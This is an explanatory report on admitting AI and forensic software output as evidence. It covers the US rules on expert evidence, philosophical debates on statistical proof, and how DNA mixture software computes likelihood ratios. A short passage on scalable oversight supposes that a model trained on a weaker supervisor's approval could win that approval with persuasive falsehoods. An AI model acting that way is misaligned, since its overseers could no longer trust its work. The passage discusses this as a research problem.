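# When AI conclusions are probably right but cannot be shown to a judge

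## Being right, being reliable and being checkable

Some computer programs, including AI systems and forensic laboratory software, reach conclusions that are very probably true but that nobody can demonstrate to the person who has to act on them. This problem arises in law when a court must decide whether a jury may hear a program's output, and in AI safety research when people or weaker AI models have to supervise a system that is better at the task than they are. In this report, the judge is whoever must accept or refuse the conclusion, such as a court, a human supervisor or a model that scores another model's work. A conclusion is checkable if the judge can test it with the time, skill and access they have, so the same conclusion can be checkable for one judge and not for another.

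In an invented case, somebody sets fire to a warehouse at night, and a camera across the road records eleven seconds of a hooded figure walking away. Investigators run the clip through a program that identifies people by their walk. It compares the clip with films of the 400 people who have worked at the warehouse and returns one name, Tom Harker. When the program's makers tested it on 2,000 clips of known people, it gave the right name for 1,980, or 99%. But the program is a neural network, so its behaviour comes from millions of numbers adjusted by training on examples, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Its makers cannot say which features of the walk led it to Harker's name.

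### Four properties that come apart

Someone who calls this "good evidence" could mean any of four things:

- The conclusion is true: Harker is the person on the film.
- The method is reliable: on clips like this one, it seldom gives a wrong name.
- The evidence is admissible: the court will let the jury hear it.
- The evidence is sufficient: together with whatever else there is, it is enough to convict Harker of arson.

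A conclusion can be true even when the method behind it is unreliable. If a detective had put all 400 names in a hat and drawn Harker's, the conclusion would be just as true, but nobody should act on it. A reliable method can also produce a false conclusion. The program gave a wrong name for 20 of the test clips, by the same process that gave the right name for the rest, and nothing in the output marked those 20 as different. Under American law, expert evidence can be reliable without being correct. "The expert does not have to be right," wrote Judge Bove (2026) in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, a federal appeals ruling on DNA software, because the legal standard for reliability is lower than the standard for correctness.

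A reliable method can also produce evidence that no jury will hear. Suppose a good microphone recorded Harker telling his lawyer that he started the fire. Nobody doubts the microphone, but the conversation is privileged, meaning the law protects it from use in court. Admitting unreliable evidence is a much more worrying failure. Daniel Capra is the reporter of the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules. In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), he recounts concluding from a 2017 symposium and a report by presidential science advisers that courts were admitting forensic evidence even though virtually all the forensic disciplines were inherently subjective, with basic premises that nobody had established empirically and no indication of how often they erred.

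Admissible evidence can fall far short of deciding a case. Harker's staff pass is relevant because it makes his presence at the warehouse a little more probable, but 399 other people had one. Even a perfect identification from the film would not show that Harker lit anything, because the figure in it is only walking.

### Reasons and track record

The prosecutor could support the identification with a witness or with the program's track record. A former colleague might watch the clip and say that the man is Harker because he has dragged his left foot since he broke an ankle. The judge can look at the foot, send for the hospital record and ask how many of the other 399 limp. Each step concerns this clip and this man, so the judge can check each one for a mistake. The program gives no reasons that the judge could check in this way. Its only support is its track record, the count of how often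 it was right on cases with known answers. That count concerns clips in general, and the judge cannot learn from it whether Harker's clip belongs with the 1,980 the program got right or the 20 it got wrong.

Reasons are not always better than a track record. The colleague's story about the foot can be fluent and wrong, and the colleague almost certainly has no measured error rate. A track record does not depend on how well anybody talks. The defence can also test it by filming new walkers, running the program on them and counting its errors, which lets the judge check the method instead of the conclusion.

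That switch has a drawback, because the count is only as good as the test behind it. The testers must have known the correct answer for each clip (the ground truth) and reported the failures along with the successes. The test clips must also resemble the case at hand. If the makers filmed all 2,000 walkers by daylight on a level pavement, 99 in 100 is weak evidence about a hooded figure on a wet road at night.

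Judge Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, set out a draft federal rule, Rule 707, which would govern AI output that a party offers without an expert witness. The committee's draft note treats explanation as the normal way to show that a method is reliable, and a track record as a permitted substitute. Under the note, if nobody can explain how a process reached its result, the court should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe the machine's training and by proving a low error rate, for example through validation studies (tests on samples with known answers).

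None of this is law. In May 2026 the committee decided to consult technical experts before going further. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are getting closer to shelving the AI rules altogether.

### Why a correct conclusion may resist showing

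Harker's prosecutor has no reasons to offer because none exist in human terms. The network processes the clip through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and nobody has found a way to redescribe them as "he drags his left foot". Giving the defence every number in the network would not help them understand its conclusion, so the track record is more or less the only support available.

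Secrecy is a different problem. Suppose the program does follow written rules about stride length and hip angle, but its maker keeps the source code that implements them a trade secret. The reasons then exist, and a court could order the maker to disclose them. Courts disagree about when to order this. Bove upheld the admission of a DNA program's result even though the defence did not get the source code.

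An argument can be too long for a judge to check even when every step is visible. If the program printed its whole reasoning in plain English, in three million steps, a reader who spent one minute on each would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years, and a single bad step could invalidate the conclusion. Researchers devised debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, partly to spare the judge most of such reading.

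A rule may also bar a reason that is short, clear and convincing. If the program had picked out Harker from the recording of his talk with his lawyer, a jury could follow the inference in a minute but would never hear it. Improving the program would not change that. The investigators' best hope is to find other evidence that supports the same conclusion. Whether they may use the barred conclusion to look for it is a separate legal question.

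It matters which of these obstacles the judge faces, because a remedy for one can be useless against another. A case can also involve more than one. For example, a defendant may win access to the source code after a year of litigation, then find that what had been kept secret was a file of numbers that doesn't explain how the system reached its conclusion.

### What a court requires before the jury hears it

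In an American jury trial, the judge decides whether the jury may hear a piece of evidence (its admissibility), and the jury decides how much it counts for (its weight). The older test of admissibility for scientific evidence comes from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 case about a lie detector based on blood pressure. It allows an expert to testify from a scientific technique only if the relevant scientific community generally accepts the technique as reliable. Some states still use this test. It means trial judges don't have to assess the science themselves, but it also excludes good methods that are too new to be generally accepted. The result can also depend heavily on who counts as the relevant community. Specialists in human gait might accept Harker's program while software engineers do not.

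In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court replaced the Frye test in the federal courts and made the trial judge a gatekeeper who must assess the method's reliability directly. Bove lists the usual factors: whether anyone can test the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, its error rate, whether standards govern its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. He calls them "just guideposts", so a judge can still admit evidence from a method that does badly on one. In Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, Mark Perlin describes the change as one from trusting authority to testing hypotheses. Perlin has a stake in the matter because he invented the DNA program in Bove's case. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the Daubert approach to experts who are not scientists.

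Harker's program could do rather well on that list. Anyone with a copy can test it, it has an error rate, and reviewers and standards bodies can examine the tests. Not one of the five factors directly concerns whether somebody can explain a particular result. The harder questions come from the text of Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony. Since December 2023 the party offering an expert has had to show the court that it is more likely than not that:

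- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a fact in issue;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- the testimony is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- the expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

Harker's lawyer should push hardest on the requirement of reliable application. The 2,000 clips are evidence that the method works on similar clips, but someone still has to show that this result applies to eleven seconds of night footage. Since nobody knows which features the program responds to, nobody can say with much confidence whether the hood matters. The same requirement limits what the expert may claim. The tests support saying "the program gave the right name in 99 per cent of tests", but not "this is certainly Harker". In its note to the 2023 amendment,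 the committee advised trial judges to obtain an estimate of the method's known or potential error rate where possible, and told forensic experts to avoid claims of absolute certainty where a method is subjective.

The rule was amended partly because many federal courts had been leaving these questions to the jury. If an expert had too few facts or had misapplied the method, the courts treated the defect as affecting the weight of the testimony, not its admissibility. Capra remarks in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* that Daubert has language to suit everyone. A lenient judge can cite the passage that prescribes cross-examination for "shaky but admissible" evidence, and a strict one can cite the passage on gatekeeping. Cross-examination is at least a real remedy when the expert is human. The gait program cannot take the stand, so if the judge leaves its flaws to the jury,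 jurors may have even less chance than the judge of finding them.

The standards of proof also differ and are easy to confuse. Under Rule 104(a), the party offering evidence must establish the facts that make it admissible by a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. The Supreme Court settled that in 1987, and Furman reports that the committee now proposes adding the standard to the rule's text. Rule 104(b) sets a looser standard for evidence whose relevance depends on some further fact, requiring only that a jury could reasonably find that fact. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

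The program's 99 per cent is not a point on this scale. The trial judge decides whether the method is more likely than not to be reliable enough, not whether Harker is guilty. A judge who thinks that 60 per cent likely can find the requirement met, and the jury would still have to decide the whole question of guilt.

All of this assumes that an expert testifies. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, argues that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). Rule 707 was drafted to close this gap by applying Rule 702's standards to such output. Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, to cover statements by AI. Until the gap is closed, the officer who ran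 the program might get Harker's name before a jury more easily than a specialist who had studied it for years.

### The judge in scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the study of how people could supervise AI systems on tasks when they cannot check the work unaided. A developer may want a model to write a large program or a long piece of research, and a person, or a weaker model that the developer trusts more, has to score the result. The score is often used as a reward in training. Like the court, this judge is less capable at the task than the party presenting the conclusion, has limited time, and must either follow the reasons or rely on a record.

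Supervising an AI differs from trying a case in other respects. Supervision has no defendant and no obvious counterpart to the rules that protect one even at the expense of accuracy, so a supervisor can use any evidence that helps. A supervisor may also score thousands of similar answers, whereas a court decides about Harker once. The supervisor can therefore plan for an error rate of one in a hundred and keep measuring it by including questions with known answers. But a model trained on the supervisor's verdicts gets better at whatever wins approval, while the gait program stays the same whether the jury convicts or acquits. If the supervisor cannot check the work, a persuasive falsehood may win approval as easily as the truth, and the model's track record from before that training may no longer apply.

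## Why a high probability is not always accepted as proof

Even if the jury does hear that the gait program is right 99 times in 100, it must still decide whether that is enough to convict Tom Harker. Courts are reluctant to find against anybody on statistics alone, and most people who think about such cases share the reluctance. Textbooks treat a preponderance of the evidence, the civil standard, as anything above 50%, and people who put a number on proof beyond reasonable doubt tend to say 90 or 95%. The puzzle of statistical evidence is why the reluctance remains even when the statistics clear these thresholds, which would seem to be enough if the standards of proof are simply probabilities.

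### A bus in Winthrop

In 1941, Betty Smith was driving in Winthrop, Massachusetts, when an oncoming bus forced her into a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". She sued Rapid Transit, the only company licensed to run a bus line on that street. The trial judge ruled for the company without letting the jury decide, and the state's highest court agreed. Justice Spalding (1945), in *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc*, pointed out that private or chartered buses could also use the street. He wrote that the "mathematical chances" perhaps somewhat favoured Smith, but that this was not enough. Quoting an earlier case, he said that a party proves a fact only when the evidence produces "actual belief" in it, even if doubts remain.

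The real case is more complicated than the versions philosophers have made from it. Nobody gave the court a percentage. There was also a timetable, according to which a Rapid Transit bus was due to leave the far end of the route at 12:45 for a thirty-minute trip, so one of the company's buses should have been coming towards her at about the right time.

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) describes a hypothetical case in which a bus causes harm and a witness who is right about 70% of the time says it belonged to the Blue Bus Company. A court can find against the company on her word. If the court instead has only undisputed evidence that Blue Bus owns 70% of the buses in the area, the risk of a mistake is still 30%, but the court will typically refuse to make the same finding.

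### Gatecrashers, prisoners and looters

In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The organisers could show that any given spectator had more likely than not sneaked in. By the textbook standard, they should win against every spectator, including the 499 who paid. Enoch and his co-authors use a more extreme version in which only ten of the thousand bought tickets, so the probability that any given spectator sneaked in is 99%.

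The legal scholar Charles Nesson moved the problem into criminal law in 1979. In his example, 24 of the 25 prisoners in a yard join in killing a guard, but nobody can tell which one took no part. Each prisoner is 96% likely to be guilty. The philosopher Martin Smith uses looting as his example in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* (2018). During a riot, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop. The shop sold only one of the televisions and gave no receipt for it. The police stop Joe, who is carrying one of the televisions, and learn nothing else about him.

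Convicting Joe of theft just because he is 99% likely to be a thief seems plainly wrong. Smith compares this with a case in which a witness says she saw Joe steal a television, and the police then find it in his possession. That could well be enough to convict him. But the witness might be lying and somebody might have planted the television, so the probability that Joe is guilty may be below 99%. People still seem willing to convict him in this case and not in the first.

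Psychologists have found the same reluctance in experiments. According to the philosopher Lewis Ross, they call it the Wells effect, after a 1992 study. Courts are not entirely consistent, though. In *Kaminsky v. Hertz Corp.* (1980), a Michigan court held Hertz liable for damage caused by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, on evidence that Hertz owned 90% of such trucks.

### A causal link to the fact

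Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suspected that what people miss in these cases is a causal connection. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

- A verdict against somebody requires individualized evidence as well as a high enough probability.
- Evidence is individualized only if it has an appropriate causal connection with the defendant's having caused the harm.
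- A company's share of the vehicles in town has no such connection with a particular accident.
- So that share cannot support a verdict by itself, however large it is.

In her example, a weaving cab causes an accident in a town where Red Cab operates 60% of the cabs. If a witness says the cab looked red, the cab's color would explain why it looked that way to him. The evidence could also be a cause of the accident. If Red Cab had thrown its drivers a drunken party that evening, the party would help explain why one of its cabs was weaving. Or the evidence and the accident might share a cause. If a drunk driver crashed another red cab, or perhaps the same one, four blocks further on, his drunkenness could explain both crashes.

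Thomson accepts some statistics as individualized evidence. For example, a rejected job applicant might show that the racial makeup of an employer's workforce differs sharply from that of the local population. Those figures qualify because an intention to discriminate would explain both them and the rejection.

Thomson also tries to explain why the causal connection matters. Alfred knows that Bert holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery, and tells him, "I know you are going to lose." Bert throws the tickets away. Even if the tickets lose, Bert can complain, because Alfred invited him to rely on a guarantee when he had only the odds. Thomson compares the jury's verdict to Alfred's statement. The more somebody stands to lose by a mistake, the surer the speaker should be of having a guarantee. So she would not convict Tice of murder in a case where two guns fired 100 pellets at a man, 95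 of them from Tice's gun, and a single pellet killed him. Tice certainly tried to kill the man, and 95% would satisfy more than two thirds of the judges in a survey she cites, but nothing connects the fatal pellet with his gun rather than the other one.

Smith's objection concerns mistaken witnesses. If the woman who blamed Blue Bus was hallucinating, the bus's colour did not cause her testimony, yet a court that heard her unchallenged would have been entitled to believe her. Thomson can reply that jurors need only be more or less sure that the causal connection exists. That seems right, but her critics can then ask what "more or less sure" means if not "highly probable", and why a high probability of a causal connection should count for more than a high probability of guilt.

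### Sensitivity to the truth

A belief is sensitive if the believer would most probably not have held it had it been false. Enoch and colleagues introduce the idea with two lottery tickets. In the first case, you hold a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and the draw has taken place, but you haven't heard the result. You don't know that you lost. In the second, you hold a ticket with better odds and don't find its number in the newspaper. Allowing for misprints, the chance that you won is again one in a million, but most people would say you know you lost. If you had won, the newspaper would probably have printed your number, whereas the odds in the first case would have been the same whether you won or lost.

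The two Blue Bus cases differ in the same way. If another company's bus had caused the harm, a fairly reliable witness would probably not have blamed Blue Bus, but Blue Bus would still have owned 70% of the buses. A finding based on its market share is therefore insensitive, and so is a finding against a gatecrasher based on the number of unsold tickets.

This explains the intuition, but it may not justify the law. Enoch and colleagues ask whether you would rather your children lived under a criminal justice system that convicts only on sensitive evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They choose the second and call a preference for the first a kind of fetishism. They defend the legal rule by appealing to incentives instead. John is outside the stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket. If 98% of the crowd are gatecrashers and the courts convict on that figure, they will convict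 him whether he pays or not, so he may as well climb the fence. The law deters him only if his punishment depends on what he does, which is also what makes a conviction sensitive.

I think this is the best reason anyone has given for the law, as opposed to philosophers, to care about sensitivity. It does not cover every case, because, as the paper concedes, some would-be offenders know that no crime will happen unless they commit it, so they face no risk from the statistics as long as they obey the law.

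Smith argues against the explanation that courts require sensitive evidence, meaning evidence that would not exist if the accusation were false. Suppose the bus did belong to Blue Bus, but the witness had a grudge against the company and would have blamed it whoever owned the bus. Her testimony is insensitive, yet a court that doesn't know about the grudge may properly rely on it. Or suppose Joe took a television only because he saw other people looting. Had he not stolen it, he would have gone home without one, and there would have been no evidence against him. The statistics are now sensitive to his guilt but no more acceptable as proof. A more serious problem is that the court cannot apply the test without first deciding whether Joe is guilty, because the evidence may be sensitive if he is the looter but is not if he is the one customer who paid.

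### Errors that call for an explanation

Smith's own proposal avoids this difficulty. He says that evidence gives a conclusion "normic support" if it would take more explanation for the evidence to be true and the conclusion false than for both to be true. If the witness named Blue Bus and the bus belonged to somebody else, something must explain the mismatch. She lied, or she hallucinated, or another company was using the logo. If Blue Bus owned 90% of the buses and the bus belonged to somebody else, there may be no further explanation, because it could just happen to be one of the other 10%. Similarly, Joe could just happen to be the customer who paid.

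A court can apply this test without deciding in advance whether Joe is guilty. The test also makes sense of the Hertz decision, because a yellow truck with a Hertz logo that did not belong to Hertz would need an explanation, whatever percentage an expert gave. Smith would also keep a probability threshold, because so many things can distort a witness's memory that even a normically supported conclusion may not be very probable.

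Enoch and colleagues doubt that Smith's notion of "calling for an explanation" is any less mysterious than the distinction it is meant to explain. Blome-Tillmann, in *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, offers a counterexample and concludes that normic support cannot explain the reluctance to accept a high probability as proof. Smith also admits that he has not shown why the legal system should value normic support. A wrongful conviction does the same damage to the person convicted whether or not the error has an explanation.

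### Ruling out the relevant alternatives

Sarah Moss holds that legal proof requires knowledge. She draws on the view that you know something only if you can rule out the relevant alternatives. To know that the bird in the garden is a goldfinch, you have to rule out the other birds that live nearby, but not a clever mechanical toy. Whether an alternative is relevant can depend partly on morality. Moss's "rule of consideration" says that people forming opinions about a person are often morally required to keep in mind that he may be an exception to the statistics. The possibility that Joe paid is then relevant, and a figure of 99% cannot rule it out, because that figure allows for the one person who did pay. A witness who watched Joe walk past the till could rule it out.

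Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, argues for rejecting the account because it depends on that moral rule. The rule might also apply to the witness. If 30% of such witnesses are mistaken, fairness to Joe might require the jury to keep in mind that she could be one of them, and then hardly anybody could be convicted. Moss needs to explain why morality makes one possibility of error relevant but allows the jury to ignore the other.

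In *The Reasonable and the Relevant*, Georgi Gardiner applies the same theory of knowledge to legal proof, but she does not think a court must have knowledge. She builds on John Maynard Keynes's distinction between the probability of a conclusion and the weight of the evidence for it. New evidence always adds weight, even if it lowers the probability, and it can address a specific way the conclusion might be wrong. In Joe's case, a receipt from the shop, or a search for one, would do that, but another count of the stolen televisions would not.

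### Is the intuition simply wrong?

Legal probabilists think that standards of proof are, or should be, thresholds of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) calls this a minority view among legal scholars. Hedden and Colyvan (2019), in *Legal Probabilism*, defend it with qualifications, and suggest that there may be no objection in principle to convicting on statistics. The main argument for the view is accuracy. If courts' estimates are well calibrated, then 95% of the defendants they think 95% likely to be guilty are guilty, and a court that convicts only above that line will be right in at least 95% of its convictions. Refusing to convict Joe, who is one of 100 people with the same evidence against them, means letting off 99 thieves to protect one customer, while courts continue to convict on eyewitness evidence that is probably less reliable.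 Ferdinand Schoeman suggested in 1987 that the reluctance to convict on statistics might simply be an irrational bias.

Martin Smith's *Against Legal Probabilism* replies by supposing that a security camera identifies the other 99 people who carried televisions out of the shop. The evidence against each is the same as the evidence against Joe, so a court that convicts Joe has to convict all 100, knowing that one of them paid. The probabilist can answer, correctly, that every working legal system convicts some innocent people, but accepting a risk of mistakes is different from handing down 100 convictions for 99 thefts. I find this persuasive for looters, gatecrashers and prisoners. As Smith acknowledges, it does not show that statistics can never be enough, because not all statistical evidence applies equally to a group that must include somebody innocent.

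Other probabilists accept the courts' decisions and say that the probabilities in the examples are wrong. A plaintiff's failure to bring anything better than a market share may itself be evidence against her. This explanation fits the Winthrop case fairly well, since somebody presumably drove the 12:45 bus, but Spalding's opinion mentions no testimony from a driver and no inspection of a bus. It fits the thought experiments less well, because their inventors stipulate that there is nothing more to find. *Just Probabilities* (Lee-Stronach, 2023) instead combines Thomson's causal analysis with formal methods of causal inference. On this view, proof is still a matter of probability, but working out the right probability takes more than statistics.

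### A DNA match and nothing else

Suppose the police know that a murderer left a bloodstain. They compare its DNA profile with a database and get a "cold hit", a match with a man whom nothing else connects to the crime. A match does not always make guilt highly probable. If one person in a million has the profile and five million others could have left the stain, about five of them should match too, so the chance that the police have the right man is roughly one in six. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly DNA evidence supports one hypothesis over another, does not by itself give the probability of guilt. The case is harder when the profile is so rare that this probability is very high even after accounting for other possible matches. American courts have convicted people on little or nothing more than a cold hit.

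On Thomson's account, the match looks like individual evidence, because it would be explained by the man having left the blood. But the stain directly shows only that somebody with this profile left it, much as a driver might see that a vehicle was a cab without seeing whose cab it was. The inference that this man left the stain depends on how rare the profile is.

Enoch and colleagues treat DNA as an exception to the usual suspicion of statistical evidence because a match does seem to be sensitive to the truth. If the suspect had not committed the crime, the police would very probably not have found his DNA at the scene. The incentive problem does not arise either, since would-be murderers can hardly ever know in advance whether DNA at the scene will match theirs. Smith replies, as he did about Joe, that the match is sensitive only if the suspect is guilty.

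Under Smith's own test, however, a cold hit alone gives no normic support. A contaminated or planted sample would need explaining, but two people might share a profile by chance, which would need no explanation. He does not conclude that these convictions are wrong, and allows that they may instead be a reason to doubt his test. Di Bello, in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support*, argues that if cold hits fail, virtually all other trial evidence fails too. One reason to think so is that a witness can pick out an innocent man who happens to look like the culprit.

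On the relevant alternatives view, the answer depends on the facts. If the man has an identical twin, the twin is a relevant alternative, and the match does not rule him out. An unrelated person with the same profile may be too remote to matter if the profile is rare enough. A probabilist would convict once the probability, properly calculated, passed the threshold. Smith's argument about the security camera gives no reason against convicting when one person matches, but it would if two people matched a stain that only one person could have left.

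### An AI system that names a person

The gait program identified Harker from the eleven seconds of film. Suppose a second program does not use the film. It was trained on the staff records of businesses that had suffered arson, and it picks Harker out of the 400 employees because of some combination of his age, address, shifts and disciplinary history. Suppose it also gave the right name 99% of the time in tests on past cases.

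The 99% figure doesn't make either output bare statistics. As Ross points out, one could also calculate an error rate for eyewitnesses, and philosophers have no clear statement of what makes evidence statistical. The two programs differ in what they respond to. If Harker walked past the camera, his walk helped to produce the pattern on the film, and that pattern led the program to give his name. If another employee had walked past, the film would have been different and the program would probably have given a different name. On the causal account, that makes the output individual evidence, much like the testimony of a witness who recognised him. On the sensitivity account, the usual objection to statistics doesn't apply to it.

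The staff records would have been the same whoever lit the fire, so the program would have named Harker even if a colleague did it. Its output is like the Blue Bus Company's market share, but based on more variables. Thomson's test complicates this a little, because a cause of the crime can also count as individualized evidence. If the program picked Harker because he had just received a final warning, the warning might have given him a motive, whereas his postcode probably has no such connection to the fire. With a neural network, perhaps nobody can tell which of these led to the output, and therefore whether it passes her test.

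Normic support is harder to apply to the gait program. When a witness identifies the wrong man, people expect to find a reason, such as bad light or a grudge. If the program does, the hood may have caused the error, which would be an ordinary explanation. But two employees may also just walk alike, which looks like a coincidental DNA match. Unless somebody knows which kind of error the program makes, it is unclear whether its output gives normic support. The records program's output seems not to give it, since an innocent employee could just happen to have records like an arsonist's.

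The gait program also cannot rule out that the figure was a stranger, because it always returns an employee's name. A test on clips of known people does not measure how often it mistakes a stranger for an employee. If an outsider could realistically have broken in, the 99% does not apply.

A real system may use both the film and the staff records. It could then return Harker's name mainly because of the records, and the output would look the same. Investigators can partly check this without understanding the network. They can keep the records fixed, replace the film with one of another employee, and see whether the name changes. If the name stays the same, the program is not identifying anybody from the film. If it changes, the film matters, but the program might still be responding to Harker's coat, which somebody else could have borrowed.

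## How DNA software turns a mixture into a likelihood ratio

Suppose investigators of the warehouse fire also find a petrol can behind the building, and a swab of its handle contains DNA from two people. A laboratory uses a computer program to compare the swab with Tom Harker's DNA. The program calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of this laboratory result if Harker's DNA is in the mixture, divided by its probability if the DNA came from two other people.

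Forensic scientists call this kind of software probabilistic genotyping. American courts have admitted results from two such programs, TrueAllele and STRmix. Perlin's company, Cybergenetics, makes TrueAllele, and government laboratories in Australia and New Zealand developed STRmix. Both are statistical models with published equations, so they are much less opaque than the neural network that recognised Harker's walk.

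### What the laboratory measures

Forensic DNA tests examine places on the chromosomes where a short piece of DNA repeats a number of times that varies from person to person. Each place is called a locus (plural loci), and the repeating pieces are called short tandem repeats. At a locus named Penta E, for example, the sequence AAAGA repeats between 5 and 24 times. Each version of a locus is an allele, which analysts name by its number of repeats. A person inherits one allele from each parent, and the pair is that person's genotype at the locus, such as 7,14. The 20 alleles at Penta E can form 210 pairs. A standard test covers 15 or more loci.

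The laboratory makes millions of copies of the DNA at these loci. A machine then sorts the copies by length and measures the light from their fluorescent labels. The result is a chart of peaks called an electropherogram. A peak's position gives the number of repeats, and its height shows roughly how much DNA with that allele was in the sample. If all the DNA came from one person, each locus has one or two peaks, and an analyst can usually read the genotype by eye.

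### Why mixtures are hard to read by eye

Two people can have up to four alleles between them at a locus, and the chart does not show which alleles belong together. If they share an allele, their DNA adds up in a single peak. The copying process causes further trouble:

- Stutter is a small false peak, usually one repeat shorter than the real allele. North Carolina's state laboratory, in the Forensic Biology Section's *Procedure for Analysis and Interpretation of STR DNA Profiles* (2026), lists average stutter heights from 1.9% to 10% of the real peak, depending on the locus. Somebody who left a tenth as much DNA as the main contributor can produce peaks of about the same size.
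- Drop-out is a missing allele. When there is very little DNA, chance variation in the copying can leave a real allele too faint to detect.
- Drop-in is a stray allele that comes from none of the contributors.

These problems have become more common as tests have become more sensitive. According to *Developments in forensic DNA analysis*, laboratories now often recover mixtures from objects that people have merely handled, with many contributors and no one the analyst can assume is present.

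Analysts used to deal with this by setting a threshold, treating each peak above it as an allele and ignoring the rest. *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* (Perlin, Dormer and colleagues, 2014) describes a mixture in which the Penta E locus had peaks of about 600 units at alleles 7 and 14, and about 300 units at 10 and 12. The obvious reading is that one person with 7,14 left twice as much DNA as another with 10,12. But the manual method recorded only that the four alleles were present, so it treated all ten pairs they could form as possible. Guidelines issued in 2010 introduced a second, higher threshold to guard against drop-out. The two shorter peaks fell below it, so the locus was left out of the calculation. Virginia's laboratory identified 375 cases in which the higher threshold had made a result weaker or inconclusive, and it sent evidence from 144 cases to Cybergenetics.

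### From peaks to weights

Probabilistic genotyping keeps the peak heights and asks how well each possible combination of genotypes would explain them. First an analyst removes obvious artefacts from the data and decides how many people contributed. STRmix then repeats a cycle that Gill, Benschop and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*, describe roughly as follows:

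1. Pick a locus and propose a genotype for each contributor, such as 12,15 for one person and 9,12 for the other.
2. Make small random changes to the estimates of how much DNA each person left, how degraded it was and how well each locus copied.
3. Calculate how tall every peak should be on those assumptions, including stutter.
4. Calculate how probable the observed heights would be if the assumptions were right.
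5. Accept or reject the proposal by a rule that favours better explanations but sometimes accepts a worse one, so that the search does not get stuck.

The fourth step needs a model of how much peak heights vary by chance. STRmix allows more relative variation for low peaks than for tall ones, as *Improving the Utilization of STRmix™ Variance Parameters as Semi-Quantitative Profile Modeling Metrics* explains. So if two peaks should be equal under a proposal, heights of 60 and 90 count less against it than heights of 600 and 900.

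After many thousands of cycles, the program discards the early ones, which depend on an arbitrary starting point. Each set of genotypes is then weighted by the share of the remaining cycles the program spent on it. This kind of random sampling is called Markov chain Monte Carlo, and the programs use it because there are too many combinations to try them all.

TrueAllele uses a different model of peak heights but the same general approach. Since the sampling is random, two runs on the same data give slightly different answers. Perlin and colleagues ran 101 comparisons twice and found that the two likelihood ratios typically differed by a factor of about two, which hardly matters when a ratio is in the billions.

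### One locus by hand

For the petrol can, hypothesis H₁ is that the DNA came from Harker and one unknown person. H₂ is that it came from two unknown people, neither of them related to Harker. The likelihood ratio is:

LR = Σ w(S) × Pr(S | H₁) ÷ Σ w(S) × Pr(S | H₂)

Here S is a possible set of genotypes for the two contributors, and w(S) is the weight the program gave that set based on the peaks. Pr(S | H) is the probability of that set if hypothesis H is true, before anybody looks at the peaks. It depends on how common the alleles are and, under H₁, on Harker's genotype. Σ means the program adds the products for all the sets.

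Suppose one locus has peaks of 200 units at allele 9, 1,000 at allele 12 and 800 at allele 15. If we ignore drop-out and drop-in to keep the arithmetic short, the main contributor must be 12,15. The second person has a 9 and possibly one of the other alleles. The best explanation is that the second person is 9,12, because their 200 units at allele 12 would explain why that peak is higher than the one at 15. The weights and genotype frequencies in the table are invented.

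| Second person's genotype | Weight | Share of population | Weight × share | Ratio for somebody with this genotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,12 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.028 | 22.6 |
| 9,9 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 6.5 |
| 9,15 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 3.2 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.031 | |

Harker's genotype is 9,12. If he was the second contributor, only the first row is possible, so the top of the fraction is 0.70. If he was not, the second contributor could have any of the three genotypes, so the bottom is the total of the weighted shares, 0.031. The main contributor's genotype is equally probable under both hypotheses, so it cancels. The ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.031, or about 22.6. If the peaks had shown for certain that the second contributor was 9,12, the ratio would have been 1 ÷ 0.04, or 25.

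TrueAllele calculates the same kind of number differently. It first calculates the probability that the unknown contributor has each genotype, given the peaks. In this example, the probability for 9,12 is 0.028 ÷ 0.031, or about 90%. It then divides this by the genotype's share of the population, 4%, which again gives 22.6. For the real Penta E locus in Virginia, TrueAllele calculated a probability of 98% for 10,12, compared with 2.7% in the population, for a ratio of 37, while the manual method gave 4.

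Scientists generally treat the loci as independent, so the program multiplies their ratios. If two more loci gave Harker ratios of 8 and 0.5, his total would be 22.6 × 8 × 0.5, or about 90. The 0.5 counts against him because the data at that locus are twice as probable if he did not contribute. Nine loci with a ratio of 22.6 each would give about 1.5 trillion. The ratio of 11.5 trillion in the case Bove decided is also a product of ratios from separate loci. For the whole Virginia mixture, TrueAllele's ratio was about 21 quadrillion, while the two manual methods gave about 11 million and 1 million.

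### What the analyst decides

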